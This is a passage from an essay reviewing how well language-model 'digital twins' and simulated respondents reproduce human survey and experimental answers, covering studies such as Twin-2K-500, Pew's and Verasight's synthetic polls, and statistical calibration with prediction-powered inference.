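An invented example shows why adding more experiments of the same kind doesn't help much. Suppose a model's fidelity has a standard deviation of 15 points between kinds of task, and 10 points between tasks of the same kind. If a researcher tests it on *N* tasks, spread equally over *K* randomly chosen kinds, the standard error of its average fidelity is

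√(15²/K + 10²/N).

This is 6.2 points with 160 tasks of 6 kinds, but 3.7 with only 40 tasks of 20 kinds. Adding a thousand more tasks of the same 6 kinds would reduce the 6.2 only to 6.1. The number of choices matters even less, because ten million key presses in bandit tasks contain no information about how people answer questions on immigration.

Several of Centaur's developers have since written more cautiously about what such models can do. They did not respond to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study, but in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) write that these models may rely on shortcuts, drift towards an average participant, or fail in truly new situations. They recommend using the models to generate hypotheses and continually checking the models against known human effects. They also suggest that a smaller, purpose-built simulator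 may be better for some kinds of task. They still maintain that the data Centaur generates are often hard to tell from human data.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a larger version of the dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses from hundreds of experiments. It adds studies of children and comparisons between cultures, and records participant details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers. These additions fill some of the gaps that Binz and colleagues listed, and should let researchers test whether a model can simulate a particular kind of person.

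However, an experiment that is new to a model may still be similar to those it was trained on. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* tests models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that are absent from Psych-101, but 10 of them involve bandits, decisions or planning, which Psych-101 already covers. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* uses scenario experiments from Cui and colleagues' collection, which are closer to what many social scientists run. It trains a model on 63 of these studies and tests it on 15 others. All 78 come from the same five journals, and only one of the 15 test studies is from experimental psychology.

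## Digital twins tested on new studies and opinion polls

Centaur's developers fine-tuned a language model on many people's choices. Researchers who make digital twins usually leave the model unchanged and give it extensive information about one person. They hope that twins will differ from one another as much as people do, and that each will answer from a real person's history instead of a stereotype. Two early studies reported that twins came close to matching their human counterparts. But when a larger study asked participants from one of them new questions, their twins predicted the answers barely better than personas with only 14 demographic details.

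### How researchers compute scores of 85% and 88%

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. These twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), by Toubia and colleagues, is a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions. Twins built from it scored 88% on questions the researchers had held back.

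Both scores are relative accuracies, which means that the researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the human retest accuracy.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Twin-2K-500 twins' accuracy was 72% before it was divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers. Since the result of that division was 88%, people's accuracy must have been about 82% (72/0.88).

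The 72% is not the share of answers that the twins got exactly right. It measures how close they came:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's and the person's answers) / (length of the scale).

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her digital twin answers 6, the twin's accuracy on that question is 1 − 1/6, or about 83%. A twin that missed every answer on this scale by one point would get the same score overall.

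Random answers also do well on this measure, scoring 0.629 in Peng and colleagues' later studies. If they scored the same on the original Twin-2K-500 questions, their relative accuracy would be 0.629/0.82, or about 77%, which is only about 11 percentage points below the twins' 88%.

Peng and colleagues have other reservations about the two early studies. Park and colleagues' data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. If a participant told the interviewer how often she goes to church, for example, her twin could answer a survey question about religious attendance by repeating what she said. Both studies also relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. The Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in their human counterparts.

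### Nineteen new studies with the same people

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025. The team included Toubia, who had also worked on the original dataset. 1,784 people took part, many in several studies, which gave a combined sample of 13,506.

The studies covered subjects such as politics, privacy, creativity, luxury goods and hiring. Some used established experimental designs, while others were unpublished or new. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, including how willing people were to share an article and how likely they were to apply for a job. They also preregistered their main measures of the twins' performance, but did not predict how well the twins would do.

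Each twin was GPT-4.1 given a prompt of about 128,000 characters containing one person's earlier answers. More than half of these answers came from personality questionnaires. The rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, prices, and classic experiments on biases. The twin then answered the same questions as its human counterpart, including the same version of any experiment.

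The researchers compared these full twins with three baselines. The first used random answers and no language model. The second, which they call an empty persona, gave the model the questions but no information about the person. The third added 14 demographic details, such as age, education, income, religion and political party.

| | Accuracy | Average error on a 1–7 scale | Correlation across people |
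|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 2.23 points | 0.00 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 1.60 points | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 1.52 points | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.51 points | 0.20 |

Full twins were 0.119 more accurate than random answers. The model achieved 0.105 of this gain without knowing anything about the person. Demographics added 0.012, and the other 486 answers added 0.002, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company that collected over two hours of answers from each customer would have gained almost no accuracy over one that asked 14 quick questions.

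The twins' accuracy on the new studies was 74.8%, no worse than the 72% in the original test. The questions differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy doesn't seem to have dropped sharply on unfamiliar material. The main difference between the tests is that the new one included baselines, which showed that little of the accuracy came from knowing the person.

### An average about as accurate as asking ten people

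Many researchers want to know the average answer rather than individual answers. Across the 164 outcomes, the twins' average differed from the human average by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations. The difference was statistically significant for 105 outcomes after a strict correction for the number of tests.

Peng and colleagues translate this error into a number of people. If answers have a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* randomly chosen people has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Setting this equal to 0.352σ gives

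n = 1 / 0.352² ≈ 8,

which they round to ten. Even this is slightly generous to the twins, because it compares their average error with a standard error, which gives more weight to large misses. The average error of a sample is about 0.8σ/√*n*, and it equals 0.352σ with only five people.

By either calculation, a researcher would estimate the average answer to one of these questions better by asking 20 people than by simulating 2,000. The twins might still be worth using if she has hundreds of questions, or if real participants are very hard to reach. Newer models may do better. In Bang and colleagues' tests on older survey questions, Claude Fable 5.2, given no information about any particular person, was worth 23 respondents.

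### Correlation across questions and across people

Peng and colleagues' average correlation of 0.197 is much lower than the one Park and colleagues reported. Much of the gap may arise because Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with their twin's across many questions, while Peng and colleagues correlated people's answers with their twins' across the whole sample, separately for each outcome.

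The two measures can differ widely. In an invented example, three people rate their agreement with four statements from 1 to 7, and every twin gives the average human answer.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cara | Every twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I keep my promises | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| I like meeting new people | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| I enjoy speaking in public | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| I would lie for money | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
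| **Correlation with twin across questions** | **0.89** | **0.97** | **0.95** | |

The correlations across questions are very high because nearly everyone claims to keep promises and few people admit that they would lie for money. But the twins all give identical answers, so a researcher can't use them to find out whether Ana or Ben is more sociable. For the same reason, the correlation across people is undefined for each statement, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

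A high correlation across questions can therefore come entirely from knowing which statements are popular. A company that wants to know who will buy its product, or a campaign that wants to know who might change their vote, needs the correlation across people. If both variables follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.197 means the twins would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

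Part of that small advantage comes from some participants seeing different versions of a question or being in different experimental conditions. A model can predict that one version will get higher ratings without knowing who is answering, which is why the empty persona reached a correlation of 0.08.

Adding the 500 answers raised the correlation from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197, but barely changed the accuracy. To show how this can happen, Peng and colleagues describe two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control, one answering 2 and the other 4. Their digital twins might both answer 3 when given only demographics, and 3 and 5 when given the full information. Each prediction is still one point off, but the twins are now in the right order.

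In the actual data for this outcome, correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins' personality data probably included closely related questions. So twins can be useful for ranking people on a trait that their earlier answers cover well, even if the average result across 164 outcomes is poor.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis, and it is more exploratory than the comparison with the baselines.

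Peng and colleagues call the first pattern insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were close to the answers the model gave with an empty persona. On a scale from 0 to 1, full twins were on average 0.175 from the empty persona's answers and 0.252 from the real person's. Peng and colleagues would like twins to be closer to the person than to the empty persona, but a twin can fail this test even if it forecasts well. Suppose the model with an empty persona answers 4 on a seven-point scale, and a woman's earlier answers justify moving her prediction to 4.5. If she then answers 6, her twin is closer to the empty persona than to her, even though it used her earlier answers properly.

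The second distortion is stereotyping, or relying too much on demographics. Full twins differed by only 0.132 from twins built on demographics alone, much less than they differed from the real people. The same objection applies here. The accuracy scores are better evidence. The extra 486 answers moved the twins' predictions by 0.132, or about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but brought them only 0.01 points closer to the truth. Some of the movement was random, since the researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0.7. The rest must have been split almost equally between improvements and new mistakes.

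Accuracy also varied between groups, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The models may have learned from more text by educated and well-off people. The scale could partly explain the result for moderates if they choose the middle option more often. On a seven-point scale, a twin's answer can be at most three points from the middle option, but up to six points from an option at either end.

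The twins also accepted the use of algorithms in hiring more readily than their human counterparts did, so a company that asked twins how applicants would feel about an automated interview would get too favourable an answer. The twins expressed more trust in other people as well, and Peng and colleagues describe them as both "pro-human" and "pro-technology", which they call ideological bias. But when the twins rated the creativity of ideas, they gave lower ratings to ideas attributed to humans.

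The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins didn't show the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose a product when the researcher adds a similar but clearly worse one. Even though the twins' prompts included the person's own results on cognitive tests, they also displayed perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 did in Aher and colleagues' study.

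The twins sometimes behaved irrationally in well-known experiments. In a classic design published in 2003, they showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with the preselected option, but they showed none in a new design. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the classic result from its training data. A researcher who had validated the twins only on the classic experiment would have wrongly expected a default effect in the new one.

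### Where the twins did better, and whether experts could tell

The correlation across people was higher for outcomes involving cognitive skills, personality, social behavior and technology use. It was lower for politics and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The twins seemed more inclined than people to give that answer.

Peng and colleagues also asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. The real effect for humans fell within the 95% confidence interval of the forecasts in all five experiments, but the real effect for twins fell outside the corresponding interval in three. Although five experiments are too few for a precise comparison, the result suggests that researchers may not be able to rely on their own sense of when a simulation will work.

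### Pew's synthetic polls

*Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) presents a September 2026 Pew Research Center test that also used digital twins, so personas of only a line or two can't explain its poor results, particularly for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026), says the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

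Both errors could arise if every twin gave whichever answer is more common in its party. The example below uses invented numbers and two parties of the same size.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, real support | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Policy A, simulated support | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Policy B, real support | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Policy B, simulated support | 100% | 100% | 100% |

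The simulation turns a 30-point gap between the parties into a 100-point gap on policy A, and a comfortable majority into unanimity on policy B. Actual digital twins use more information than a party label, so their errors should be less extreme, but they will distort results in the same way if they choose the most likely answer too often.

The simulated total for policy A is only five points off, so a pollster who checked only national totals would miss that the simulation is useless for understanding either party. Pew Research Center mentions similar findings from other studies and its own earlier experiments, in which AI-generated estimates stereotyped groups, understated disagreement and represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Pew accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but considers asking real people part of the point of polling.

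### Familiar and unfamiliar poll questions

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* measures errors of this kind. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in poor results for twins. In one experiment, synthetic respondents answered questions about Donald Trump's job performance, the congressional vote and housing rules. Trump's approval rating was about four points off, which is tolerable for some purposes. But the errors for Black and Hispanic respondents averaged roughly 15 points, and in some small groups they reached 30.

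The model also gave the wrong answer for about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump. If 55% of the sample disapproved, those mistakes alone would move the total by 11 points. The total was only four points off, so the simulation must also have made many mistakes in the other direction. Because Verasight could compare each synthetic respondent with a real one, differences in who was polled can't explain these errors.

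The best of Verasight's methods came within about two points on Trump's approval and the congressional vote, but it was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters have published Trump's approval rating for years, and party membership predicts most of it, whereas few people have a well-known position on housing rules. A pollster who validated twins on presidential approval would be testing them on one of the easiest questions, while the questions she has no data for are more likely to resemble the one about housing rules.

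Elections provide a test without leakage, since nobody knows the result beforehand. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares predictions for 14 races. In predicting the margin between the two parties, the synthetic data had a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. With only 14 races, the difference could be partly luck. A good result would also be little evidence of accuracy on other subjects, because a forecaster can predict many Senate races fairly well from the state's past votes.

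### Whether better twins are possible

Peng and colleagues' main results come from one model, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. They also tested whether other models made better twins, including GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on Twin-2K-500. None beat the original GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0, a setting that raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.232 and the accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752. Centaur did worse than the GPT models. Verasight also found that newer models didn't help. Models released in late 2026 are considerably stronger, and Bang and colleagues' results suggest that they predict populations better, but that doesn't show whether they can tell one person from another.

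The limit may instead lie in the information the twins were given. Peng and colleagues tested this with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Unlike the twins, it learned from some participants' real answers to each new question, then predicted the other participants' answers. Even with all 500 earlier answers and 650 people to learn from, it made predictions whose correlation with the human answers stayed below 0.29. Since XGBoost did no better after training on hundreds of answers to the same question, a language model that has seen none can hardly be expected to reach 0.8. A better method might exceed 0.29, but the result suggests that the earlier answers contain limited information about the new ones.

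The twins' most favourable result also comes from this comparison. Their correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on data from about 180 people, and their accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on about 75. A company deciding which customers to contact first about a new product could therefore skip a study of about 180 people, if a weak ranking is enough. But for estimating how popular the product will be, the same twins are no more useful than data from ten people.

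Giving the model more text of the same kind probably won't help much. Peng and colleagues replaced the 128,000-character prompt with a summary of about 13,000 characters, which stated, for example, how a person's extraversion compared with other people's. The twins performed about equally well. Interviews might do better because people can explain their reasons and bring up things no questionnaire asks about. Investors seem to think so, since Simile, a startup based on Park and colleagues' work, recently raised $100 million. To find out, someone would have to interview a group of people, ask them questions on subjects the interviews didn't cover, and compare how well the answers of interview twins and demographic personas correlate with the real answers across people.

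Peng and colleagues released the human answers, the twins' answers and the code from the 19 studies, so researchers can already test other methods on the same 164 outcomes and compare them with the original twins. But developers can now also train on those answers, so a high score will become harder to interpret over time. New questions would solve this, but for privacy reasons only the Columbia team can contact the original participants again. Anyone else who wants a fresh test has to recruit a new group and ask them hundreds of questions first.

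## Matching a study's claims to what was validated

Digital twins of a company's customers can rank those customers usefully but give a poor estimate of how many will buy. Whether the twins are valid therefore depends on which result the company wants to report. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* therefore has researchers name the type of claim before they collect evidence for it. It warns against checking only that a model performs a task well and then writing as if the model worked like a human mind.

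A test battery shows a researcher how often a simulation's predictions have been right. Suppose a simulation picked the more effective of two messages in 40 of 50 past experiments, and it now picks message A. The researcher can forecast that A will do better and cite that record, but she can't report that A did better, because no human participant has read it. She needs human answers to the target task to report that, though sometimes a small number is enough.

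### What each claim needs

| Claim | What the battery has to show | New human data needed? |
|---|---|---|
| This draft question is confusing | Nothing, if a reader can see the problem | No |
| Message A works better than B | Correct direction on past effects of similar size, including null results | Yes, unless it is only a forecast |
| Message A raises support by 4 points | Clearly smaller errors than a prediction of zero effect | Yes, unless it is only a forecast |
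| 60% of adults agree | Small errors on similar questions in the same population | Yes, unless it is only a forecast |
| Women agree more than men | Correct differences between women and men on past questions | Yes, from both groups |
| Message A works because it makes people feel guilty | No battery score can show this | Yes, from an experiment that changes guilt |
| The result also holds for a group outside the battery | No score applies to this group | Yes, from that group |

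When a researcher uses a language model to look for flaws in a study's design, she can check any flaw it flags, for example by rereading question 7 to decide whether it asks two things at once. If the model flags nothing, she has learned little unless someone has tested it on questionnaires with known flaws and counted how many it missed.

**Direction.** Hullman and colleagues describe simulations of four social situations, including an auction and bargaining over a mug. The simulations predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Many effects in social science are small, so testing a model on large, famous effects would make it look more reliable than it will be on a typical target task. They also expect a simulated ranking of study designs to be coarser than it looks, and suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside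 the eventual human results so that others can see how much coarser.

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans answered two questions about vaccines. They gave the models six facts about each person, including age, education and party. Of these people, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe and 4% disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, while GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. A researcher's estimate of how common vaccine distrust is would therefore have depended heavily on which model they used.

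Predicting individual answers well doesn't guarantee an accurate distribution either. When Huang and Lee rewrote the prompt as a formal survey record, Claude matched more individual answers on the other question, about confidence in federal oversight, but its predicted distribution moved further from the human one. They conclude that researchers need to validate individual predictions and distributions separately.

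On vaccine safety, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 0.60 points on a five-point scale for Democrats and 1.62 for Republicans. Errors that differ this much between parties can distort the predicted gap between them, so the task set has to test predictions of that gap directly.

A simulation can reproduce an effect through a mechanism unrelated to the one that produces it in people. Asking the simulated participants to explain their answers does little to reveal that mechanism, because a model's stated reasons can leave out parts of the prompt that changed its answer, as Hullman and colleagues note.

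An apparent mechanism may also depend on how the researcher asks. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how winning or losing various sums would feel. When the models rated one sum at a time, eight of nine assistant models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, although people in the same task rate the two about equally. When two of the models rated all the sums together in one prompt, the asymmetry disappeared in one and reversed in the other. A researcher who had used only the first format might have built a theory on the asymmetry. Simulations can suggest mechanisms, but testing one in people requires changing the proposed cause and seeing whether their behavior changes.

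If a test battery covers only American adults, a model's score on it doesn't establish how well the model simulates Peruvian farmers. Scores for many other groups would give a researcher an idea of how much fidelity tends to vary between groups, but not whether the model simulates these farmers poorly. She can offer the simulated result for them as a hypothesis.

### Correcting simulated answers with a human sample

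Most of the claims in the table need human data, but a researcher who has collected some can still use the simulation. Statistical calibration uses the human sample to estimate the model's average error and remove it. As an example with invented numbers, suppose she wants the population's average rating of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

1. She draws 10,000 personas from the population and simulates their answers. The average is 62.
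2. She asks 400 randomly chosen people from the same population. Their average is 51.
3. She simulates those same 400 people, using the same model and prompt. The average is 60, so the model's answers are 9 points too high on average.
4. She subtracts the error from the large simulation: 62 − 9 = 53.

The result differs from the human average of 51 because the simulation contains information about who happened to be in the sample. The model predicts that these 400 people would average 2 points lower than the population (60 instead of 62), so the correction raises the human average by 2. If she skipped step 3 and compared the 400 people's real answers with the large simulation, she would calculate an error of 11 and end up back at the human average of 51.

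The general form is the prediction-powered estimator:

estimate = H − λ (S₄₀₀ − S₁₀₀₀₀),

where *H* is the human average, S₄₀₀ is the average simulated answer for the same people, S₁₀₀₀₀ is the average of the large simulation, and λ is a weight that determines how far to trust the model. In the example, the estimate is 51 + 2λ. A weight of 1 gives 53, as above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation.

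The method comes from prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for any situation with a few correct measurements and many easily obtained predictions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives examples such as medical records and satellite monitoring of the environment. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) applied it to studies that combine human and simulated participants. They treat human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as "potentially informative observations". *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) extends the design to large public surveys combined with census data.

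The model can be badly biased and the corrected estimate will still be right on average in large samples. This depends on several assumptions:

- The people and the personas come from the same population, or the researcher can reweight them to match it. A sample of students corrects the model's errors about students.
- The model didn't learn from the answers in this human sample. It may have read about the subject, so this is a weaker condition than having no leakage at all.
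- The researcher simulates both sets of answers in exactly the same way.
- In an experiment, she assigns people to conditions at random.

Subtracting the model's average error also corrects only the overall average. If the model's errors in two groups cancel out, the difference between the groups stays as wrong as before. To correct a subgroup difference, the researcher has to estimate the error in each group, which requires enough human participants in both.

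### How many people the simulation is worth

The gain in precision depends on *r*, the correlation across people between human and simulated answers. With very many simulated answers, the best weight is

λ = r × (standard deviation of human answers / standard deviation of simulated answers).

The simulation then accounts for a share r² of the variance in people's answers, and only the rest contributes to the uncertainty. The variance of the estimated mean falls from σ²/n to σ²(1 − r²)/n, so *n* people are worth

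n / (1 − r²).

The last column of the table assumes that the researcher always uses a weight of 1 and that the simulated answers have the same spread as the human ones. The variance is then σ²(2 − 2r)/n.

| Correlation *r* | 1,000 people with the best weight | 1,000 people with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 625 |
| 0.35 | 1,140 | 769 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 2,778 | 2,500 |

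At a correlation of 0.2, about what the digital twins reached on new questions, a weighted correction using simulated answers is worth 42 extra people in a study of 1,000. Without weighting, the researcher loses the equivalent of 375 people, even though the simulated answers are nearly free. An unweighted correction adds all the random variation in the simulated answers to the estimate, and at low correlations this outweighs the information in them. It helps only if the simulated standard deviation is less than 2r times the human one, where r is the correlation. Under-dispersion, usually a problem, therefore reduces the loss here. If the simulated spread were 0.53 of the human spread, the 1,000 people would be worth about 935 instead of 625.

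*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. Several later estimators are guaranteed to be more precise than human data alone, unlike the original, which uses a weight of 1. *From Narratives to Numbers* (2024) describes the weighted version as never worse than the classical method. This guarantee holds for large samples. With 50 people, the researcher also has to estimate the weight from those 50 and may get it wrong.

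Actual gains from adding simulated responses have been small. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. By the same arithmetic, this implies a correlation of about 0.35. Even an unlimited number of simulated decisions would have raised the total to only about 11,400. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two large surveys with 100 human answers.

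*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) illustrates what a better model could do. The software it describes recommends how to divide a budget between people and predictions. In one example, the budget is $5,000, each person costs $5, and each prediction costs one cent. The budget would pay for 1,000 people alone, but the software recommends 970 people and 7,500 personas, with two predictions for each persona, one per condition. This lowers the expected standard error from 0.0595 to 0.0431, almost as much as doubling the number of people would. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the predictions in this example by adding noise to the true answers. The predictions' correlations with those answers are about 0.64 and 0.77, far above what the moral dilemmas imply.

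Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to estimate the model's error would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. At a correlation of 0.35, she often would be. Calibration is more attractive if participants are expensive to recruit, or if an experiment has so many conditions that 14% more precision in each saves a lot of money.

### Committing to a setup in advance

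Researchers can also choose an estimator because it gives a flattering result. In van Loon and Kanopka's artificial data, the true effect is 0.30. The estimate is 0.50 from the human data alone, and between 0.15 and 0.37 from the six estimators that use predictions. All the confidence intervals include the true value, so the methods work as they should. But only some of the intervals exclude zero, so a researcher who looked at all seven results could choose whether to report a significant effect.

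Researchers have far more choices of model and prompt, as Cummins showed with his 252 configurations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) ran one experiment in 2,430 ways to test anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an arbitrary number. Depending on the setup, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check.

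Vaccaro proposes a preregistration form for such experiments. The researcher gives the exact model version, the full prompts, the temperature and the number of retries. She also states how she will handle refusals and unusable answers, and which outcome and statistical test will determine the conclusion. She discloses how many prompts and models she tried in the pilot. For a simulation study, I would add the battery tasks, the pass marks and the calibration method to the form.

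Preregistration usually works because the data don't exist yet. With a language model, researchers can run the whole study before preregistering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, prevent this by having researchers commit to using a model that hasn't been released. Researchers develop the procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then take their result from the first eligible model released.

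Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. In the other, they judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 setups on 20 models, looking for false effects. When a setup produced one, it disappeared with the next model in 73.9% of cases on the reviews and 72.7% on the diaries. In their own preregistered test, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

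The figure for the diaries may be too favourable. A setup counted as producing a false effect if it chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. With 100 pairs, random guessing would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, and a false effect produced by chance rarely recurs, whichever model is used. The protocol also can't remove errors that successive models share, and many models exaggerate effects or portray people as too knowledgeable.

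A researcher using simulated participants faces a further difficulty, because she validated the old model but will get her result from the new one. She can solve this with Thomas and colleagues' form, which lets her require that a model pass other tasks, such as her battery, before it becomes eligible. If the new model misses the pass marks, she waits for the next one.

### Reporting and retesting

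*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026) introduces GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioral research that uses language models. A panel of 80 experts voted on the items, and each needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included. The 14 that passed include the exact model version and date of access, settings, prompts, any memory carried over between sessions, human validation of the outputs, shared code and competing interests.

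Several checklist items that matter greatly for simulated participants are optional because they didn't get enough votes. They include the risk of leakage, the reason for choosing the model, possible biases and comparisons with other models. The checklist is also about disclosure, so a researcher can complete it truthfully and still claim much more than her evidence supports. Reviewers therefore need to compare the answer on human validation with the paper's main conclusion.

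The version and date matter because the validation applies only to the model version tested. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that lets researchers fix the exact version of a closed model, promises lasting access to it and backs this up with assurances. When the version changes, the researcher should rerun the battery with the same prompt and compare the scores with the original pass marks. She should run each version several times, since some models' answers vary a good deal even when nothing has changed. Two of the models Huang and Lee tested gave almost the same answers over ten identical runs. GPT-5.4-mini was much less consistent, with an agreement of 0.60 on vaccine safety, where 1 would be perfect.

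She also shouldn't combine answers from two versions in one calibrated estimate. The error she measured belongs to the version that made it.

### A prospective test in Baltimore

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, November 2026) is an example of a study with a limited claim. It examines whether simulated participants could help choose questions for a survey. Questionnaires have little space, so their designers want to avoid questions that everyone answers alike. To do this, they need to rank the candidate questions, which is easier than predicting exact percentages.

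The Baltimore Area Survey interviews residents of Baltimore City and the surrounding county every year. The team built a digital twin of each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, using their demographics and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions new to the 2026 survey. On July 8, 2026, before the survey began, the team registered the predictions, the tests and the thresholds for success. None of the 1,161 residents who later took part had answered yet, so the model can't have memorised their answers.

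The table shows how well the simulated ranking of the questions matched the human one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The human ceiling is the correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
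| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation passed four of the six tests, failing on variance and ideology. For average answers, two simple statistical baselines built from the 2025 survey reached correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model might have seen those results, but the simulation's correlation for average answers rose to 0.80 when those questions were excluded. The low ceiling for ideology means that conservatives and liberals barely differed on most of the questions, which concerned local matters such as shops, travel and open windows.

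The same simulation would have been a poor substitute for the survey. The distribution of its answers differed significantly from that of the real residents on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the simulated residents said they walk a few times a week, compared with 16% of the real ones. On a separate question, the model predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighborhood called Homeland, but 56% knew nothing about it.

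The results for groups are also weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The rankings run from questions on which one group scores much higher to questions on which it scores much lower, so a model can do well by getting the direction right. To find the questions that separate two groups most, a designer needs to rank them by the size of the difference, regardless of direction. With questions ranked this way, the correlation was 0.48 for city and county, −0.05 for race and 0.07 for employment. The simulation could often predict which group would score higher, but a designer couldn't rely on it to choose the questions that best separate groups by race or employment.

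Bafna and colleagues suggest using simulated participants to shortlist questions by expected averages and group differences, then spending the pilot budget on the shortlist. They say the actual averages, variances and sizes of group differences still have to come from people. They note that they tested one survey in one area with one family of models, and haven't shown that designers who use the rankings choose better questions. Their test also doesn't cover whether people understand a question, which is what many researchers mean by pre-testing.

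### One study from start to finish

In this invented example, a blood service has drafted twelve letters to people who have stopped donating. It can afford to test only three of them on people, alongside the letter it sends now.

In the target task, former donors read one letter and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they are to donate in the next three months. The researcher wants to make claims about which letters are worth testing, how much the best one helps, and whether it works differently for younger and older people.

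She builds the battery from past experiments in which people in her country read one of several short appeals and then rated their intentions. She leaves out less similar tasks, such as economic games. She finds 36 experiments, randomly picks 12 for developing the prompt, and keeps the other 24 for a single final test. Eight of those 24 are unpublished experiments from charities. Each experiment compared four, eight or twelve appeals, and the simulation has to shortlist a quarter of them, as it will with the letters.

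**Pass marks.** She registers these before the final test:

| Claim | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which letters to test | Shortlist includes the most effective appeal in at least 12 of 24 experiments | 15: pass |
| Size of the effect | Squared error at least 50% below that of predicting zero | 10% below: fail |
| Difference between age groups | Correct direction in at least 18 of 24 experiments | 13: fail |

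The simulation's shortlist included the best appeal in 15 of the 24 experiments. A random shortlist would include it in six on average, and in 12 or more less than 1% of the time. The simulation succeeded in 11 of the 16 published experiments and 4 of the 8 unpublished ones. Leakage may have helped with the published ones, but eight unpublished experiments are too few to tell. She can use the simulation to choose letters, but she drops the question about age and won't report a simulated effect size.

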